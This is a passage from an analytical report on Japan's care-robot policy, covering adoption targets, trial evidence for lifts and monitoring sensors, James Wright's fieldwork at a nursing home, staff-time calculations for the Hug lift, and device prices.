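| Increase in residents per worker, in three types of facility | 0% | 1.3% | 8.1% | 33.2% |
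| Cut in total working time at leading facilities | – | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Yearly staff turnover | 15.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% | No higher than the average for all industries |
| Paid leave taken per year | 7.4 days | 8.4 days | 10.9 days | At least the average for all industries |
| Staff trained to lead the use of technology (running total) | 500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | – |

Some early results are good. By March 2026, 3,684 people had completed the training, 1,764 of them in the previous year, so the 2026 goal is within reach. The 50% adoption goal also looks attainable. In the ministry's autumn 2025 survey, about three-quarters of residential facilities, half of day centres and four in ten home-visit services had some kind of device. The official figure will instead come from the forms that providers submit when they claim an add-on for staff pay.

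The staffing indicator is the most ambitious. A special nursing home now has about 2.0 residents per worker, and an increase of 33.2% would raise that to about 2.7 (2.0 × 1.332 = 2.66). Each resident would then receive about 25% less staff time (1 − 1/1.332 = 0.249). The ministry expects the same cut in working time at leading facilities, a figure it took from trials in fiscal 2022. The 2040 goal therefore seems to depend on the average home eventually matching the trial homes' results.

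In June 2025 the cabinet adopted the 8.1% and 33.2% figures as goals for "work efficiency", according to a market study by the consultancy PwC. A separate government plan from the same month calls for a smaller change, a 20% cut in working time across the care sector by 2040, which is equivalent to 25% more residents per worker.

The 20% cut closely matches the projected shortage, since it would reduce the 2.72 million workers needed in 2040 to 2.18 million, close to the 2.15 million employed in 2022. This suggests that officials derived the figure from need, as they had in the 2010s. A 20% cut would save 96 minutes in an eight-hour shift, but the ministry reports much smaller savings for single devices. Monitoring devices saved each night worker an average of 17 minutes at 38 facilities, and record software saved about six minutes per shift at nine.

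A fair test of success would require working time per resident to fall without more overtime or worse care. A rise in residents per worker is not enough on its own, because it also happens when a home can't replace staff who leave. If the workforce stayed at 2.15 million while the need for care grew as projected, each worker would have to provide about 27% more care, even without any new technology. The ministry already tracks overtime, and facilities that claim the productivity add-on must report changes in residents' quality of life, so much of the data for this test should already exist.

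Japan Research Institute's (2023) roadmap for the industry ministry extends to 2040, but the institute judged that developers could foresee technical progress only about five years ahead. By that standard, it is reasonable to treat the 2029 goals as predictions and the 2040 goals as statements of what the government thinks the country will need.

### The spending review of June 2025

On 19 June 2025, six outside reviewers publicly questioned health ministry officials about a project to speed up the development of care technology. One asked why products that had impressed the reviewers on a site visit were so little used, and whether the ministry had considered adoption as a measure of success. According to the ministry's minutes, the officials replied that they did measure adoption, but counted a provider if it used any device, including record software. Their immediate aim was to get providers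 to use something.

The 90% goal is a weak test of care robots because the score would reach 100% if every provider bought record software, even if none added a machine that lifts or moves residents. The officials accepted that they would need to track each kind of device, but said they did not yet have enough information to set goals for each type of service. In their conclusions, the reviewers asked the ministry to track adoption in each field over time and find out why it was not rising where it remained low.

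Another reviewer pointed out that staff turnover was an ambiguous measure. A home that needed fewer workers because its machines worked well might also have higher turnover. He preferred the number of residents per worker, though he conceded that this could rise because a home was short of staff.

The sharpest disagreement was about a new support office for start-ups. The ministry proposed to judge its long-run success by how many products companies launched or improved. One reviewer objected that a product launch did not show that anyone's work had become easier. The officials answered that this project existed to bring useful products to market and that other programmes dealt with their price. Results from the 2013–17 programme support the reviewer. It produced 32 products, but few of the country's nursing homes use them to lift residents. The panel asked the ministry to consider adding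 measures of staff workload and working conditions.

### Ten million robots by 2040

*Japan reveals new Noetra plan* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in July that Japan's newest target is far larger, at 10 million robots by 2040, with nursing among the sectors that would use them. *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040* (Udinmwen, 2026) compared this with an expected fall in population of almost 11 million. The health ministry projects a working-age population of 62 million in 2040, so the plan would mean about one robot for every six people of working age.

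The two numbers are similar, which suggests that this target was also based on need, although robots would not have to replace missing people one for one. Whether Japan meets it will depend heavily on what counts as a robot. The official care list includes even bed sensors. A wheeled humanoid on trial at a hospital in Nagoya would presumably count too, but it carries dishes and does not lift or wash anyone.

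A useful check of the 2040 forecast would count the robots in use on most days that year, rather than all those ever sold, and would report care robots separately from those in factories and kitchens. It would also divide care robots into sensors, machines that carry things and machines that physically help a person. Otherwise, Japan's count could reach 10 million while care workers still lifted most residents by hand.

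## Whether the machines could do the job

A care machine can do a task if ordinary staff can use it with real residents and meet the standard that care requires. A demonstration shows less than this, because the person on the bed may be a healthy volunteer who keeps still, engineers stand nearby, and the company chooses which attempts to show. A real resident may be stiff on one side, in pain, confused or frightened, and the machine has to work safely every time.

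The official standard for transfer aids is lower than the word "robot" suggests, because it does not require a device to work without a member of staff. Under the definition reproduced by Japan Research Institute, the device must help to move a person between bed, wheelchair and toilet safely and without strain on that person, and one worker must be able to use it from start to finish. A worn device only has to ease the load on the worker's body, while a free-standing one has to supply some or all of the lifting force.

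### One transfer, step by step

The table divides a transfer from bed to wheelchair into eight steps and compares three machines. The worn suit supports the worker's back. The standing lift is a wheeled frame such as Fuji's Hug, which raises a resident who leans forward onto a padded support. The research robot is Robear, a 140 kg machine with two padded arms that could pick a person up from a bed and set them down in a wheelchair. The Japanese research institute Riken presented it in 2015.

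| Step | Worn suit | Standing lift | Research robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Judge whether the resident is fit to get up, and explain the move | Worker | Worker | Worker |
| 2. Clear the floor, set the bed height, place and brake the wheelchair | Worker | Worker, who also fetches the lift | Worker, who also makes room for the robot |
| 3. Bring the resident from lying to sitting on the edge of the bed | Worker, with back support | Worker | Not needed, because the robot lifts from lying |
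| 4. Get a secure hold | Worker | Worker places the resident's feet and chest | Worker directs the robot's arms |
| 5. Take the resident's weight | Worker, with back support | Lift, with some weight on the resident's legs | Robot |
| 6. Turn towards the wheelchair | Worker | Lift carries, worker steers | Robot, under the worker's direction |
| 7. Lower the resident into the seat | Worker, with back support | Lift, under the worker's control | Robot |
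| 8. Correct the posture, place the feet, check for pain | Worker | Worker | Worker |

The suit makes three of the eight steps easier on the worker's back but takes over none of them. The standing lift does the heavy part of three steps, but only for residents who can sit up and put some weight on their legs. Robear did the most, but it remained a research machine. With all three machines, the worker still has to judge the resident's condition, prepare the room and make sure the person is comfortable afterwards.

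Whether a machine saves labour also depends on how many workers the transfer would otherwise need. As an illustration, suppose two workers take three minutes to move a heavy resident by hand, which uses six worker-minutes. If one worker with a standing lift needs five minutes, the home saves one worker-minute and the second worker can do something else. But if one worker could move another resident alone in three minutes, spending five minutes with the lift would add two worker-minutes.

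### What the trials measured

Most trials of transfer aids relied on asking staff how they felt. Japan Research Institute collected five:

| Device | Fiscal year and setting | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle Suit Every, a worn suit | 2020, home for people with physical disabilities | 16 staff | Two more staff had no pain anywhere, and one more did not find the work tiring |
| SASUKE, which lifts a lying person on a sheet | 2018, two special nursing homes | No number given | Some staff reported less back pain and less worry about accidents |
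| Hug | 2017, special nursing home | 21 staff | 95% felt less strain, and 76% thought it helped to prevent back pain |
| Hug | 2020, geriatric health facility | 33 staff, 5 residents | After three months, 18 staff felt less strain and nine had less back pain |
| Hug | 2022, geriatric health facility | 2 residents | About 90% of staff found transfers easier, and the residents spent longer out of bed |

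The results for Hug are encouraging, since staff in all three trials reported relief. The share who felt less strain ranged from 55% to 95%, but the trials used different questions, so their results can't be combined. None of the listed results includes the minutes per transfer or the number of workers needed. The institute also notes that the evidence for more time out of bed consists of comments rather than measurements.

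The evidence for monitoring devices is much better. Between fiscal 2020 and 2023 the health ministry tested them in 155 facilities, where staff recorded how they spent their time before and after installation. Staff spent less time on night rounds and direct care, and residents' quality of life rose slightly. These trials were also limited, because the second measurement came only two or three months after installation. One private home told the institute that its staff now discovered falls and other problems after an average of 3.2 minutes, down from 23.6.

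Transfer aids may still save time despite this difference in evidence, because the ministry ran its trials to inform changes to insurance fees, and those changes mostly concerned monitoring. Buyers also wanted different things from the two kinds of device, so a wearable suit could do what most of its buyers wanted without saving any time. In autumn 2018 the health ministry surveyed 1,845 facilities for *介護ロボットの効果実証に関する調査研究事業 報告書*. Of the 245 with wearable suits, 94.7% had bought them to reduce the burden on staff and only 20.4% to make the work more efficient. For monitoring devices, 39.8% wanted efficiency and 76.0% wanted to prevent accidents.

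Kanagawa prefecture tested several kinds of device in fiscal 2024. A consultancy recruited the facilities, and staff kept records for about a month before the devices arrived and six weeks afterwards. Kanagawa University of Human Services (2025) analysed the data in *令和６年度介護ロボット実用化促進事業委託における集計及び分析業務*. When the university compared the same workers before and after monitoring devices arrived, direct care fell by 4.4 minutes and indirect work by 9.2. Both falls were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone was unlikely to produce them. The averages fell much more, from 554.8 to 500 minutes for direct care and from 885.8 to 776.3 for indirect work. But with breaks included, the earlier averages add up to about 30 hours, so they can't describe one worker's day.

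In the same project, transfer aids reduced average back pain from 2.6 to 2.2 on a five-point scale, or by about 0.6 points after adjustment for workers' age, height and weight. Staff stress rose slightly, and residents who used communication robots gained one point on a 25-point well-being scale, but both changes could have been due to chance. The university warns that there was no comparison group, that some measures had few observations, and that the participating facilities may have been unusual. The back pain result supports the earlier trials of transfer aids but shares their main weakness, which is that staff rated their own pain and knew they were testing a new device.

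The evidence on safety is also mixed. In the ministry's 2018 survey, 26.3% of the 1,262 facilities with care robots had experienced an accident or near miss connected with one. Staff mistakes were the most common cause, followed by malfunctions. Malfunctions had led to incidents at about 8% of these facilities, and staff trusting the device too much had led to incidents at about 5%. The ministry did not break the causes down by device, and most of the facilities owned monitoring devices, so these figures are weak evidence about the safety of lifting machines.

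The ministry asked facilities that owned only one kind of care robot to compare all their accidents and near misses in the six months before and after they got it. Of the 737 with only monitoring devices, 40% reported fewer and 9% reported more. Of the 196 with only robotic suits, 15% reported fewer. These comparisons are rough, partly because many facilities did not answer. Only 21.3% of facilities with robots had formally tested what the robots achieved.

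Few trials examine whether technology reduces the number of staff a home needs. *介護テクノロジー等による生産性向上の取組に関する調査及び効果測定事業 報告書* (2026) describes a trial that the health ministry began in 12 private nursing homes in 2025. The aim was to run the homes with one care worker for every 3.33 residents instead of every three. All 12 used bed sensors that track vital signs, and most also had assistants take over tasks such as cleaning. Staff recorded their work minute by minute for five weekdays before the changes and during two later periods.

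It is hard to attribute any saving in labour to the machines, because the ministry's design introduced sensors, assistants and new routines together. The workers whom managers had taken off normal care could also still step in when several residents called at once, which would not have been possible in a home that had actually cut its staff.

### Would a better machine have sold?

The simplest explanation for the stall is that the machines were not good enough, and that a capable one would have sold. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. No company sold a robot that could do all eight steps of a transfer, and facilities that abandoned transfer aids most often said they had not seen the expected benefit. By contrast, monitoring devices saved measurable time and became more widely used, and bathing aids have stayed in daily use.

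A fully capable transfer robot would also be valuable. A home with 90 residents and average staffing has about 45 workers. Suppose 60 residents each need help with six transfers a day, and each transfer takes three minutes of staff time. That is 18 hours of work a day, or 126 hours a week, which is about what three full-time workers provide. If every transfer needed two workers for three minutes, the work would take about six full-time workers. A robot that did all of this alone would free 7–14% of the home's staff time, and many homes that can't recruit would presumably want one at a reasonable price.

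But this explanation does not easily account for how few facilities have an ordinary hanging lift. The lift can take a resident's full weight and has been available for decades, yet the ministry's 2025 survey implies that only about one residential facility in ten has one. Some of the others have few residents who need one, and staff may have good reasons to avoid it other than its lifting ability, such as the time needed to fit the sling.

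Toileting sensors are a similar case. DFree, a small ultrasound sensor, warns staff when a resident is likely to need to urinate. In one trial, 12 residents had 32% fewer episodes of incontinence per day while they wore it. In another, with 18 residents in ten facilities, it cut each worker's daytime toileting work by three to four minutes a day. These samples are small, and in an earlier trial five of ten residents stopped using the sensor. It seems to have worked for some people, but toileting aids of all kinds remain rare. DFree may suit too few residents and save too little time to be worth the trouble.

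Facilities also stopped using some devices that apparently worked, such as mobility aids whose intended user was no longer there. Better engineering would not have prevented this, although a device that suited more residents might have stayed in use.

Monitoring devices spread despite obvious faults. A private home in Tochigi told the ministry that its AI cameras often detected falls only after they had happened. The home still wanted monitoring, and asked for a camera that would notice a resident starting to get up. A sensor can be useful even if it misses some events, because staff still make rounds and a false alarm only means a walk to the room. But a lifting machine that dropped one resident in a thousand would be unusable. How reliable a machine must be depends on what happens when it fails, so the standard is far higher for lifting than for monitoring.

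Japan Research Institute's study also casts doubt on how much homes wanted transfer aids. The institute estimated the potential market for each kind of product by multiplying the number of facilities that said they definitely wanted it by a typical price. This gave ¥162 billion for monitoring in facilities and ¥2.4 billion for transfer aids. Much of this gap arises because a home buys dozens of sensors but only a few lifts. The institute nevertheless judged the need for transfer aids to be relatively low, and doubted that better evidence of their benefits would increase sales much. Its judgement applies to the kind of machine now on offer, so it does not rule out strong demand for a robot that could work alone.

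If capability means doing the task safely and well, a lack of it explains why homes have no robots that move residents without a worker, but not why so few homes have a hoist. Calling a machine capable only if staff find it worth using would make the capability explanation true by definition, because any machine that failed to sell would count as incapable.

### AI-driven robots in 2026

Newer robots use AI models to interpret speech and images and to learn movements, so engineers no longer have to program each movement. Several reached Japanese care settings in 2026, but mostly for errands, patrols and conversation.

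Donut Robotics, a Tokyo start-up, has been trying out its humanoid robot cinnamon since July with Charm Care, which runs more than 100 private nursing homes. In October Charm Care agreed to buy ¥300 million of the start-up's shares. In a press release, APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026), the companies state that the robot's patrol function is complete and that residents have responded positively, but they give no figures for either. They next want the robot to go to residents who press the nurse-call button and help with what they need. They had not yet developed this when they announced the deal, and they acknowledge that the kind of AI that controls the robot's movements is at an early stage worldwide.

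The robot's public appearances show even less about care. In July, cinnamon 1 responded to gestures in a television studio, according to News On Japan's *Humanoid AI Robot Demonstrates World-First Gesture Technology*. In September, News On Japan's *Japan Bets on Physical AI* reported that its successor, cinnamon 2, had described a studio in detail when asked what it could see. The company's chief executive expected security patrols to be among the first practical uses, because a robot can be useful on patrol without moving fully on its own. In a nursing home, however, a patrolling robot has to compete with bed sensors, which can monitor every resident at once.

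D1, a wheeled humanoid made by the Japanese AI company Zeals, carried dishes at Juko Osu Hospital in Nagoya. A photograph published by Udinmwen shows the robot there, but it doesn't show how often the robot succeeded or whether it saved anyone time.

In another trial, at a care facility in Tokyo, D1 responded to spoken instructions and delivered objects, but it struggled to lift a glass jug, its arm shook as it poured, and it failed several times, according to 快科技 (2026) in *倒水手抖、拎不起水壶！日本护理机器人首测翻车*. This account is second-hand and does not name the facility, so it is weak evidence. If it is accurate, D1 could not reliably handle a jug of liquid, a much easier load than a frail person.

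Enactic, another Tokyo start-up, is developing a robot called Ena for housework. *'세탁물 정리하는 로봇, 삼킴 살피는 AI' 日 돌봄 해법은* (서, 2026) reports that at a trade fair in October, Ena shook out a T-shirt, folded it, put it in a bag and closed the zip. A member of staff was operating it by remote control, so the demonstration showed that the robot's hands could do the job, but not that its AI could. The company is training Ena for cleaning and laundry, which do not require a care worker. Starting there is sensible because a mistake such as folding a shirt badly harms nobody.

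None of these accounts describes a robot moving a resident, or reports an error rate or the working time saved. For cinnamon, the most useful figure would be the share of nurse calls that the robot resolves without a worker also having to come. Charm Care should be able to collect it, because three of its homes took part in the ministry's minute-by-minute time study.

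## Whether the machines fitted the work

Workflow fit is how well a device suits the order, timing, space and shared judgement of the work around its task. In a nursing home, lifting a resident out of bed comes between waking them and helping them to the toilet, often while another resident is calling and breakfast is about to start. A lift may raise the resident safely and still fit the work badly because staff have to fetch it from a storeroom at the far end of the corridor.

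A device can be capable of doing its task and quick to learn, but still not fit the work. Residents need no training to use Paro, a furry robot seal, because they only have to stroke it, but staff in one home found it so troublesome to supervise that they often put it out of reach. By contrast, *Robotic devices and ICT in long-term care in Japan* (Vogt and König, 2021) reports that staff at Benesse, a large care company, were sceptical of electronic records at first and needed training from colleagues, but came to accept the records, which made it faster for nurses, doctors and physiotherapists to share information.

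An observer must be able to check how well a device fits the work before staff reject it, because otherwise poor fit can't explain the rejection. For example, the observer could count the steps the device adds, time them, and check whether a second worker has to help and whether there is anywhere to leave the machine.

### Wright's fieldwork

The richest evidence on fit comes from *Robots Won't Save Japan*, by the anthropologist James Wright (2023). He did 18 months of fieldwork in Japan between 2016 and 2020. For three of those months he joined engineers at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, a public laboratory that was helping to run the government's first development programme for care robots. He also spent seven months at a special nursing home in Kanagawa prefecture, to which he gives the pseudonym Sakura. There he observed the work before any robots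 arrived, followed six-week trials of Paro, Hug (a standing lift) and Pepper (a humanoid), and recorded what happened after the robots left. He also interviewed engineers, managers and care staff.

In a 2019 article, Wright reports that Sakura had 80 residents, with an average age of 89, and 37 care staff, about half of them temporary or part-time. The residents' average care level was 3.9 out of 5. Almost all had some dementia or a serious physical disability, and more than half used wheelchairs.

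The engineers had little contact with homes like this. In *Robots Aren't the Solution to Elder Care*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, Wright said he knew of only one occasion in three months when they visited a care home and met the devices' intended users. They saw care as a series of separate tasks, such as moving a person from place to place. That is a sensible way to specify a machine, but it leaves out what staff do between the tasks. *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, a 2024 review of Wright's book by the robotics researcher Andrew Hundt, cites interviews with Japanese roboticists who did want to work with users but could not get the resources from their employers.

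Staff at Sakura lifted residents by hand. Marshall (2023), in *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won't Save Japan*, reports that each resident who needed lifting had to be lifted eight times a day, and that 86% of staff complained of back pain. Anne Allison, in a review also titled *ROBOTS WON'T SAVE JAPAN*, gives a lower figure for back problems, 58%, and an average of 400 lifts a day, which must be the total for the home. At eight lifts each, about 50 residents needed lifting, which is consistent with more than half of the 80 residents using wheelchairs.

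### Three robots at Sakura

Hug looked like the easiest of the three to justify, because so many of the staff had back pain. But the staff objected almost at once. They thought it looked frightening and said they wanted to care for people with their own hands. In a conversation with the anthropologist Jason Danely in *Relatives and Robots*, Wright recalled one worker complaining that it moved residents "like a piece of luggage".

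Hug also added work before and after every lift. Staff could not leave it in a corridor or a bedroom, because residents might trip over it, bump into its edges or press a button by mistake. So a worker had to fetch it, settle the resident on it and wheel it back to storage. Someone also had to clean and maintain it. According to Hundt, the book describes Hug as too large for some rooms and hallways, where it got in other people's way.

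When staff lifted residents by hand, they joked and gossiped with them, and they regarded touch as part of good care. With Hug, they had to give more of their attention to the machine. They rejected it before it could have taken up much of their time, which suggests that lost time was not the main reason. Many of the staff did not use the home's slings or other simple lifting aids either, so the objection was not specific to robots.

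Paro was more successful at first. It sat on the table in front of residents and wriggled and cried when they touched it or said its name, and most of the staff liked it. After a few days, one man discovered the zip under the fur and tried to take off the skin, so staff moved Paro to a table he could not reach. A woman began taking it to her room and putting it to bed. She often cried as she talked to it, and eventually she refused to eat or sleep unless it was beside her. Paro was supposed to keep residents company without a worker present, but staff decided to limit residents to a fixed time with it, under supervision.

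Pepper led group exercise sessions. Staff wheeled it to the front of the room and explained to the residents every day what it was. It needed Wi-Fi, which the home barely had, and it sometimes broke down. Residents at the back could not see it properly or make out its high-pitched voice, and the group did not really follow its instructions, so a worker stood next to it, copying its gestures and repeating its words. Residents were interested and staff enjoyed having it, but the session still took up a worker and kept that worker from talking with residents.

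Sakura's director turned down all three robots because none saved enough staff time. In Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?*, Wright observes that the care robots "themselves required care". He told Tech Won't Save Us that losing even a few minutes an hour would matter to staff already running between nurse calls, though he gave that figure only as an illustration.

A general dislike of technology does not explain the decision. Staff at Sakura already kept records on iPads, and the home later adopted robot vacuum cleaners, which did a job care workers did not want.

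### Did Paro do better than staff thought?

Hundt accepts most of Wright's argument, but he thinks the book's evidence supports a more favorable view of Paro. He focuses on Ito, a resident with dementia who was fond of animals and became strongly attached to the robot. Some staff thought Paro was "really good for Ito". Others worried that it encouraged her to withdraw into her room and her own world.

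Hundt objects that nobody ruled out the simpler explanation that Ito found the robot comforting and wanted some time alone. Other care home residents have found Paro calming and good company. If Ito felt the same, limiting her time with it took away a comfort and overrode her choice. More broadly, he complains that the book describes how residents behaved but contains little about their own views, although nearly everyone in such a home is disabled.

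Other evidence from Sakura supports this broader complaint. Allison notes that some residents did not mind the robots or even welcomed them, and that the objections came from staff. Similarly, in the trial of Hug, a couple of residents found the lift uncomfortable and others said it was fine, but staff concluded that it was too uncomfortable to use. They may have been right, because a person with advanced dementia cannot always describe pain. Either way, the staff's judgment outweighed the residents' own answers.

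Hundt's case is weaker on Ito. He writes that she wanted to eat with Paro, but in the interview Wright described a woman, apparently the same one, who would not eat without it, a serious risk for a frail person. Her crying could have been distress or relief. Hundt also suggests that attachments like this might make sense in a resident with undiagnosed autism, but he has no evidence that Ito was autistic and acknowledges the idea may not apply to any resident in the book.

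Paro could also have helped Ito without saving any work. If a resident will not eat without a robot, someone has to make sure it is clean, working and at the table by lunchtime. Hundt himself lists staff workload among the barriers to using Paro, along with cost, stigma and the risk of infection. His objection therefore does not overturn Wright's finding about labour. But Sakura turned Paro down because of its effect on the staff's work, so the rejection is poor evidence about its effect on residents. A fair test would record Ito's meals, sleep and contact with other people before, during and after the trial, and count staff minutes separately.

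An experiment with the robot dog aibo shows how the two effects can diverge. Okabe, in *Mood and behavioural effects of social robots in conversation situations*, compared conversations between nursing home residents and staff with and without the robot. With aibo there, staff spoke less and the conversation was shallower, as Wright's account would predict. But residents talked for just as long as without it, and both groups were in a better mood afterwards.

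### A morning shift in minutes

Whether a lift adds to staff's working time depends on how long each transfer takes with and without it. *Investigating proficiency using a lift-type transfer support device for effective care* (2022) reports timings of Hug from 2019. In a home that had just received it, a transfer took an average of 4.6 minutes in the second week and 3.0 minutes in the fifth. In a home that had used Hug every day for more than two years, it took 1.5 minutes. The experienced staff needed only about 0.4 minutes to prepare the device and another 0.4 to clean up afterwards, because they kept it in a corridor. Sakura's staff felt they could not keep theirs there.

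Suppose two workers have a four-hour morning shift with 20 residents, 12 of whom need lifting. Each of the 12 needs three transfers, making 36 in all: from bed to wheelchair, from wheelchair to toilet, and back to the wheelchair. Suppose also that one in six transfers needs both workers when done by hand, but one worker can do any of them with Hug.

The time for a manual lift is an assumption, so the table covers both two and three minutes. At two minutes, the 36 transfers take 84 minutes of staff time by hand (30 × 2 + 6 × 2 × 2). At three minutes, they take 126. The last row assumes that skilled staff need three minutes to fetch the lift from a distant storeroom and return it.

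| Use of the lift | Staff minutes per transfer | Total for 36 | If a manual lift takes 2 minutes | If a manual lift takes 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second week | 4.6 + 0.8 = 5.4 | 194 | 110 lost | 68 lost |
| Fifth week | 3.0 + 0.8 = 3.8 | 137 | 53 lost | 11 lost |
| Skilled staff, lift in the corridor | 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3 | 83 | 1 saved | 43 saved |
| Skilled staff, lift in a distant storeroom | 1.5 + 3.0 = 4.5 | 162 | 78 lost | 36 lost |

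The break-even point follows from a simple formula. Let $m$ be the minutes for a manual lift, $q$ the share of manual lifts that need a second worker, $d$ the minutes for a transfer with the device, and $f$ the minutes spent fetching it, setting it up and putting it away. Staff lose time overall when

$$d + f > m(1 + q)$$

With two-minute manual lifts, the right-hand side is 2 × 7/6 = 2.33 minutes, so skilled staff can spend up to 50 seconds (0.83 minutes) fetching the machine and putting it away before they lose time. The measured time was 48 seconds, so they roughly break even. With three-minute manual lifts, skilled staff can spend up to two minutes, but staff in their fifth week can spend only 30 seconds. With two-minute manual lifts, staff in their fifth week would lose time even if the machine were already beside the bed.

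Spread over two workers and four hours, the fifth-week losses come to one to seven minutes per worker per hour, so Wright's "few minutes" is plausible. The effect also grows with the size of the home. If Sakura had used Hug for all 400 daily lifts, and kept it as close to hand as the lift was in the skilled home, fetching it and putting it away would alone have taken more than five hours of staff time a day.

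Comparing total minutes also leaves out how long residents wait their turn. Before breakfast, two workers lifting by hand could get all 12 residents out of bed in about 14 minutes, counting only the lifts and assuming two minutes for each. One Hug, used by a skilled worker, would take about 28 minutes. The second worker could do something else in the meantime, but the last resident would get up later, and at Sakura everyone ate together at a set time. A second Hug would solve this but would double the price and the storage space.

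Sakura's six-week trials may have been too short for its workers to become good at using Hug, since staff elsewhere were still taking twice as long in their fifth week as staff at the skilled home. Whether more practice would have saved time overall depends on how long a manual lift takes. Suppose a home lost an hour every morning for five weeks and its staff then reached the skilled home's speed. The home would recover the lost time in about seven weeks if a manual lift took three minutes, but it would need nearly five years if a manual lift took two.

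The timings are also rough. The researchers observed only seven transfers in the second week and eight in the fifth, and the times varied so much that the improvement between the two weeks could be chance. The skilled home is a favourable case, because homes where Hug fitted badly would probably have stopped using it within two years.

Fetching time can't be the only obstacle, either. In the home that was new to Hug, two residents each had their own machine, so staff spent almost no time fetching one. They still used Hug for only 13% of those residents' transfers in the second week and 30% in the fifth, compared with 97% in the skilled home.

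A home might reasonably accept some lost time to protect its workers' backs. Eleven minutes lost every morning add up to a 40-hour working week in a little over seven months. If Hug prevented one week of sick leave in that period, the home would recover the lost time. But workers notice the delay every morning, and nobody can identify an injury that was avoided.

### What other field studies found

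Vogt and König visited four ordinary nursing homes in early 2019 and found similar problems with different machines. A home in Yokohama had bought robotic suits that support the lower back. Its manager said that even a trained worker needed at least 30 minutes and a colleague's help to put one on, so the home stopped using them. If a worker wore the suit for a whole morning and did half of the 36 lifts in the example above, putting it on would add 1.7 minutes of staff time to each lift, or 3.3 minutes if the colleague helped throughout. That could be longer than the lift itself.

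The same home tried Pepper at its reception desk, where visitors disliked it so much that the managers removed it. When the researchers came, it was standing around the corner under a grey blanket. In Kyoto, another home had bought Resyone, a Panasonic bed that splits in two so that one half becomes a wheelchair. Staff no longer had to lift residents, but residents slid on the bed's surface and staff had to hold them in place. Staff then covered the surface with a blanket, which could catch in the mechanism.

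A third home, in Nara, had one employee study new devices and ask other facilities about them before it bought anything. It had invested little in robots and had instead rebuilt its bathing area with short, deep traditional tubs, to help residents bathe more easily by themselves.

These visits usually lasted half a day, and the evidence comes from managers, who may misreport their staff's reasons. The 30 minutes, for example, is one manager's estimate. But the researchers studied different homes and mostly different devices, and they also concluded that robots often need extra adjustment by staff, whereas information technology can save time.

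Wright cites similar accounts from Denmark in his 2019 article. Care staff there rejected Telenoid, a remote-controlled robot for conversation, because it took extra time to use. In another case, staff reorganised their routines because residents with Paro needed closer observation. Extra work therefore does not always lead staff to reject a robot.

Evidence from long-term users of Hug contradicts Wright on how the lift affects conversation. In *Increase of verbal communication by long-term use of transfer-support robots*, Yoshimi, Kato and colleagues found that staff in a home with more than two years' experience of the lift talked with residents more and had lower heart rates when they used it. A worker who is not straining to hold someone up has more breath and attention for conversation, at least once the controls have become routine. At Sakura, staff were still learning the machine,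 and they valued the touch that it replaced. Hug may therefore reduce talk at first and increase it later, although no study has followed one home through both stages.

### Why sensors needed less rearrangement

A bed sensor takes very little work to use. A worker puts it under the mattress once, and it can stay there as long as the resident has the bed. If installing and adjusting it takes 15 minutes and the resident stays for a year, set-up averages about 2.5 seconds a day. Preparing and putting away Hug for a resident who needs eight lifts a day would take more than six minutes a day, even at the skilled home's speed.

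Sensors also put less time pressure on staff. A sensor collects information all night, and staff can look at it when it suits them unless it sends an alert. A lift is useful only while someone is waiting to move, so a delay holds up both the worker and the resident. Sensors leave lifting and washing to people, so workers who want to care with their own hands have less reason to object.

Staff can even add a sensor without dropping any of their existing tasks, as in the homes that kept all their night rounds. This makes sensors easy to adopt but limits their benefit, because a home saves time only if staff trust the sensor enough to skip some rounds. False alarms can use up the saving. If each one requires a minute's walk, 17 in a night would cancel the 17 minutes that monitoring saved the average night worker in the health ministry's trials.

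Other well-liked devices share some of these features. At the Yokohama home that gave up its suits, staff readily accepted headsets, which leave both hands free and need little training. Benesse helped develop a diaper that stays dry for up to eight hours instead of about two, so staff make fewer changes at night and residents sleep better. The diaper is hardly a robot, but it fits the work unusually well because it removes steps without adding any.

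### How far one nursing home can take the argument

Fieldwork in one home can show how a machine creates work that its designers did not foresee, but not how often this happens. Sakura tried one model of each robot for a few weeks and never bought any of them, so its experience is weak evidence about homes that choose a machine for particular residents and expect to keep it.

Wright also interviewed staff and managers at several Japanese homes besides Sakura that had bought care robots, as well as people from robot companies. He found substantial evidence that homes largely stopped using the machines within a few months. This is hard to reconcile with the ministry's 2025 survey, in which about four in five facilities that had acquired a transfer aid still used one. Part of the gap may exist because Wright was asking about robots in the 2010s, while most of the transfer aids in the survey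 were ordinary hoists. A home that uses a device only once a month can also truthfully report that it still uses it. Even so, the survey makes it unlikely that most buyers of transfer aids gave them up as quickly as Wright's interviews imply.

Staff elsewhere have also been more positive than those at Sakura. Vogt and König cite a 2018 survey by the recruitment service Helpman Japan that included 1,000 care workers. Those whose workplaces had transfer aids were particularly satisfied with them. In facilities with robots or information technology, 52.3% of workers were satisfied with their jobs, compared with 45.6% in facilities without. Stanford APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* reports a similar conclusion from Eggleston and colleagues, that robots can help nursing homes keep their staff. Neither result proves that the machines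 were the cause, since better-run homes may be more likely to buy technology and to treat their workers well. But both results are evidence against the idea that care workers generally reject robots.

Wright's own expectations are less of a worry. He said on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us that he had been "quite naively optimistic" about robots when he began, and that seeing them in use changed his mind.

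Some of his findings should apply to other homes better than others. A heavy lift needs space in any building, and someone has to fetch it. How much staff mind using it probably varies more, because that depends on their training and on what they value in the job. Sakura's staff accepted robot vacuum cleaners, for example, but staff at the Kyoto home were very reluctant to use similar machines. The Kyoto director blamed the age of her workforce. Vogt and König, who watched the machines moving around the home, thought residents might trip over them.

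## What the machines cost and who paid

The full cost of a device includes its purchase price, running costs (repairs, leases, data connections), the hours staff spend in training, the space it takes up and any wireless network it needs. In Japan, public money often covers most of the purchase price. The care home pays the rest, and it usually cannot charge anyone more for the resulting better care.

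### Prices

In its autumn 2025 survey, the health ministry (厚生労働省) asked owners what they had paid for their devices, leaving out rentals.

| Device | Mean price per unit | Median price per unit | Owners that gave no answer | Mean total spent by a facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring devices | ¥254,000 | ¥150,000 | 35.4% | ¥6.88 million |
| Communication robots | ¥394,000 | ¥250,000 | 38.7% | ¥2.01 million |
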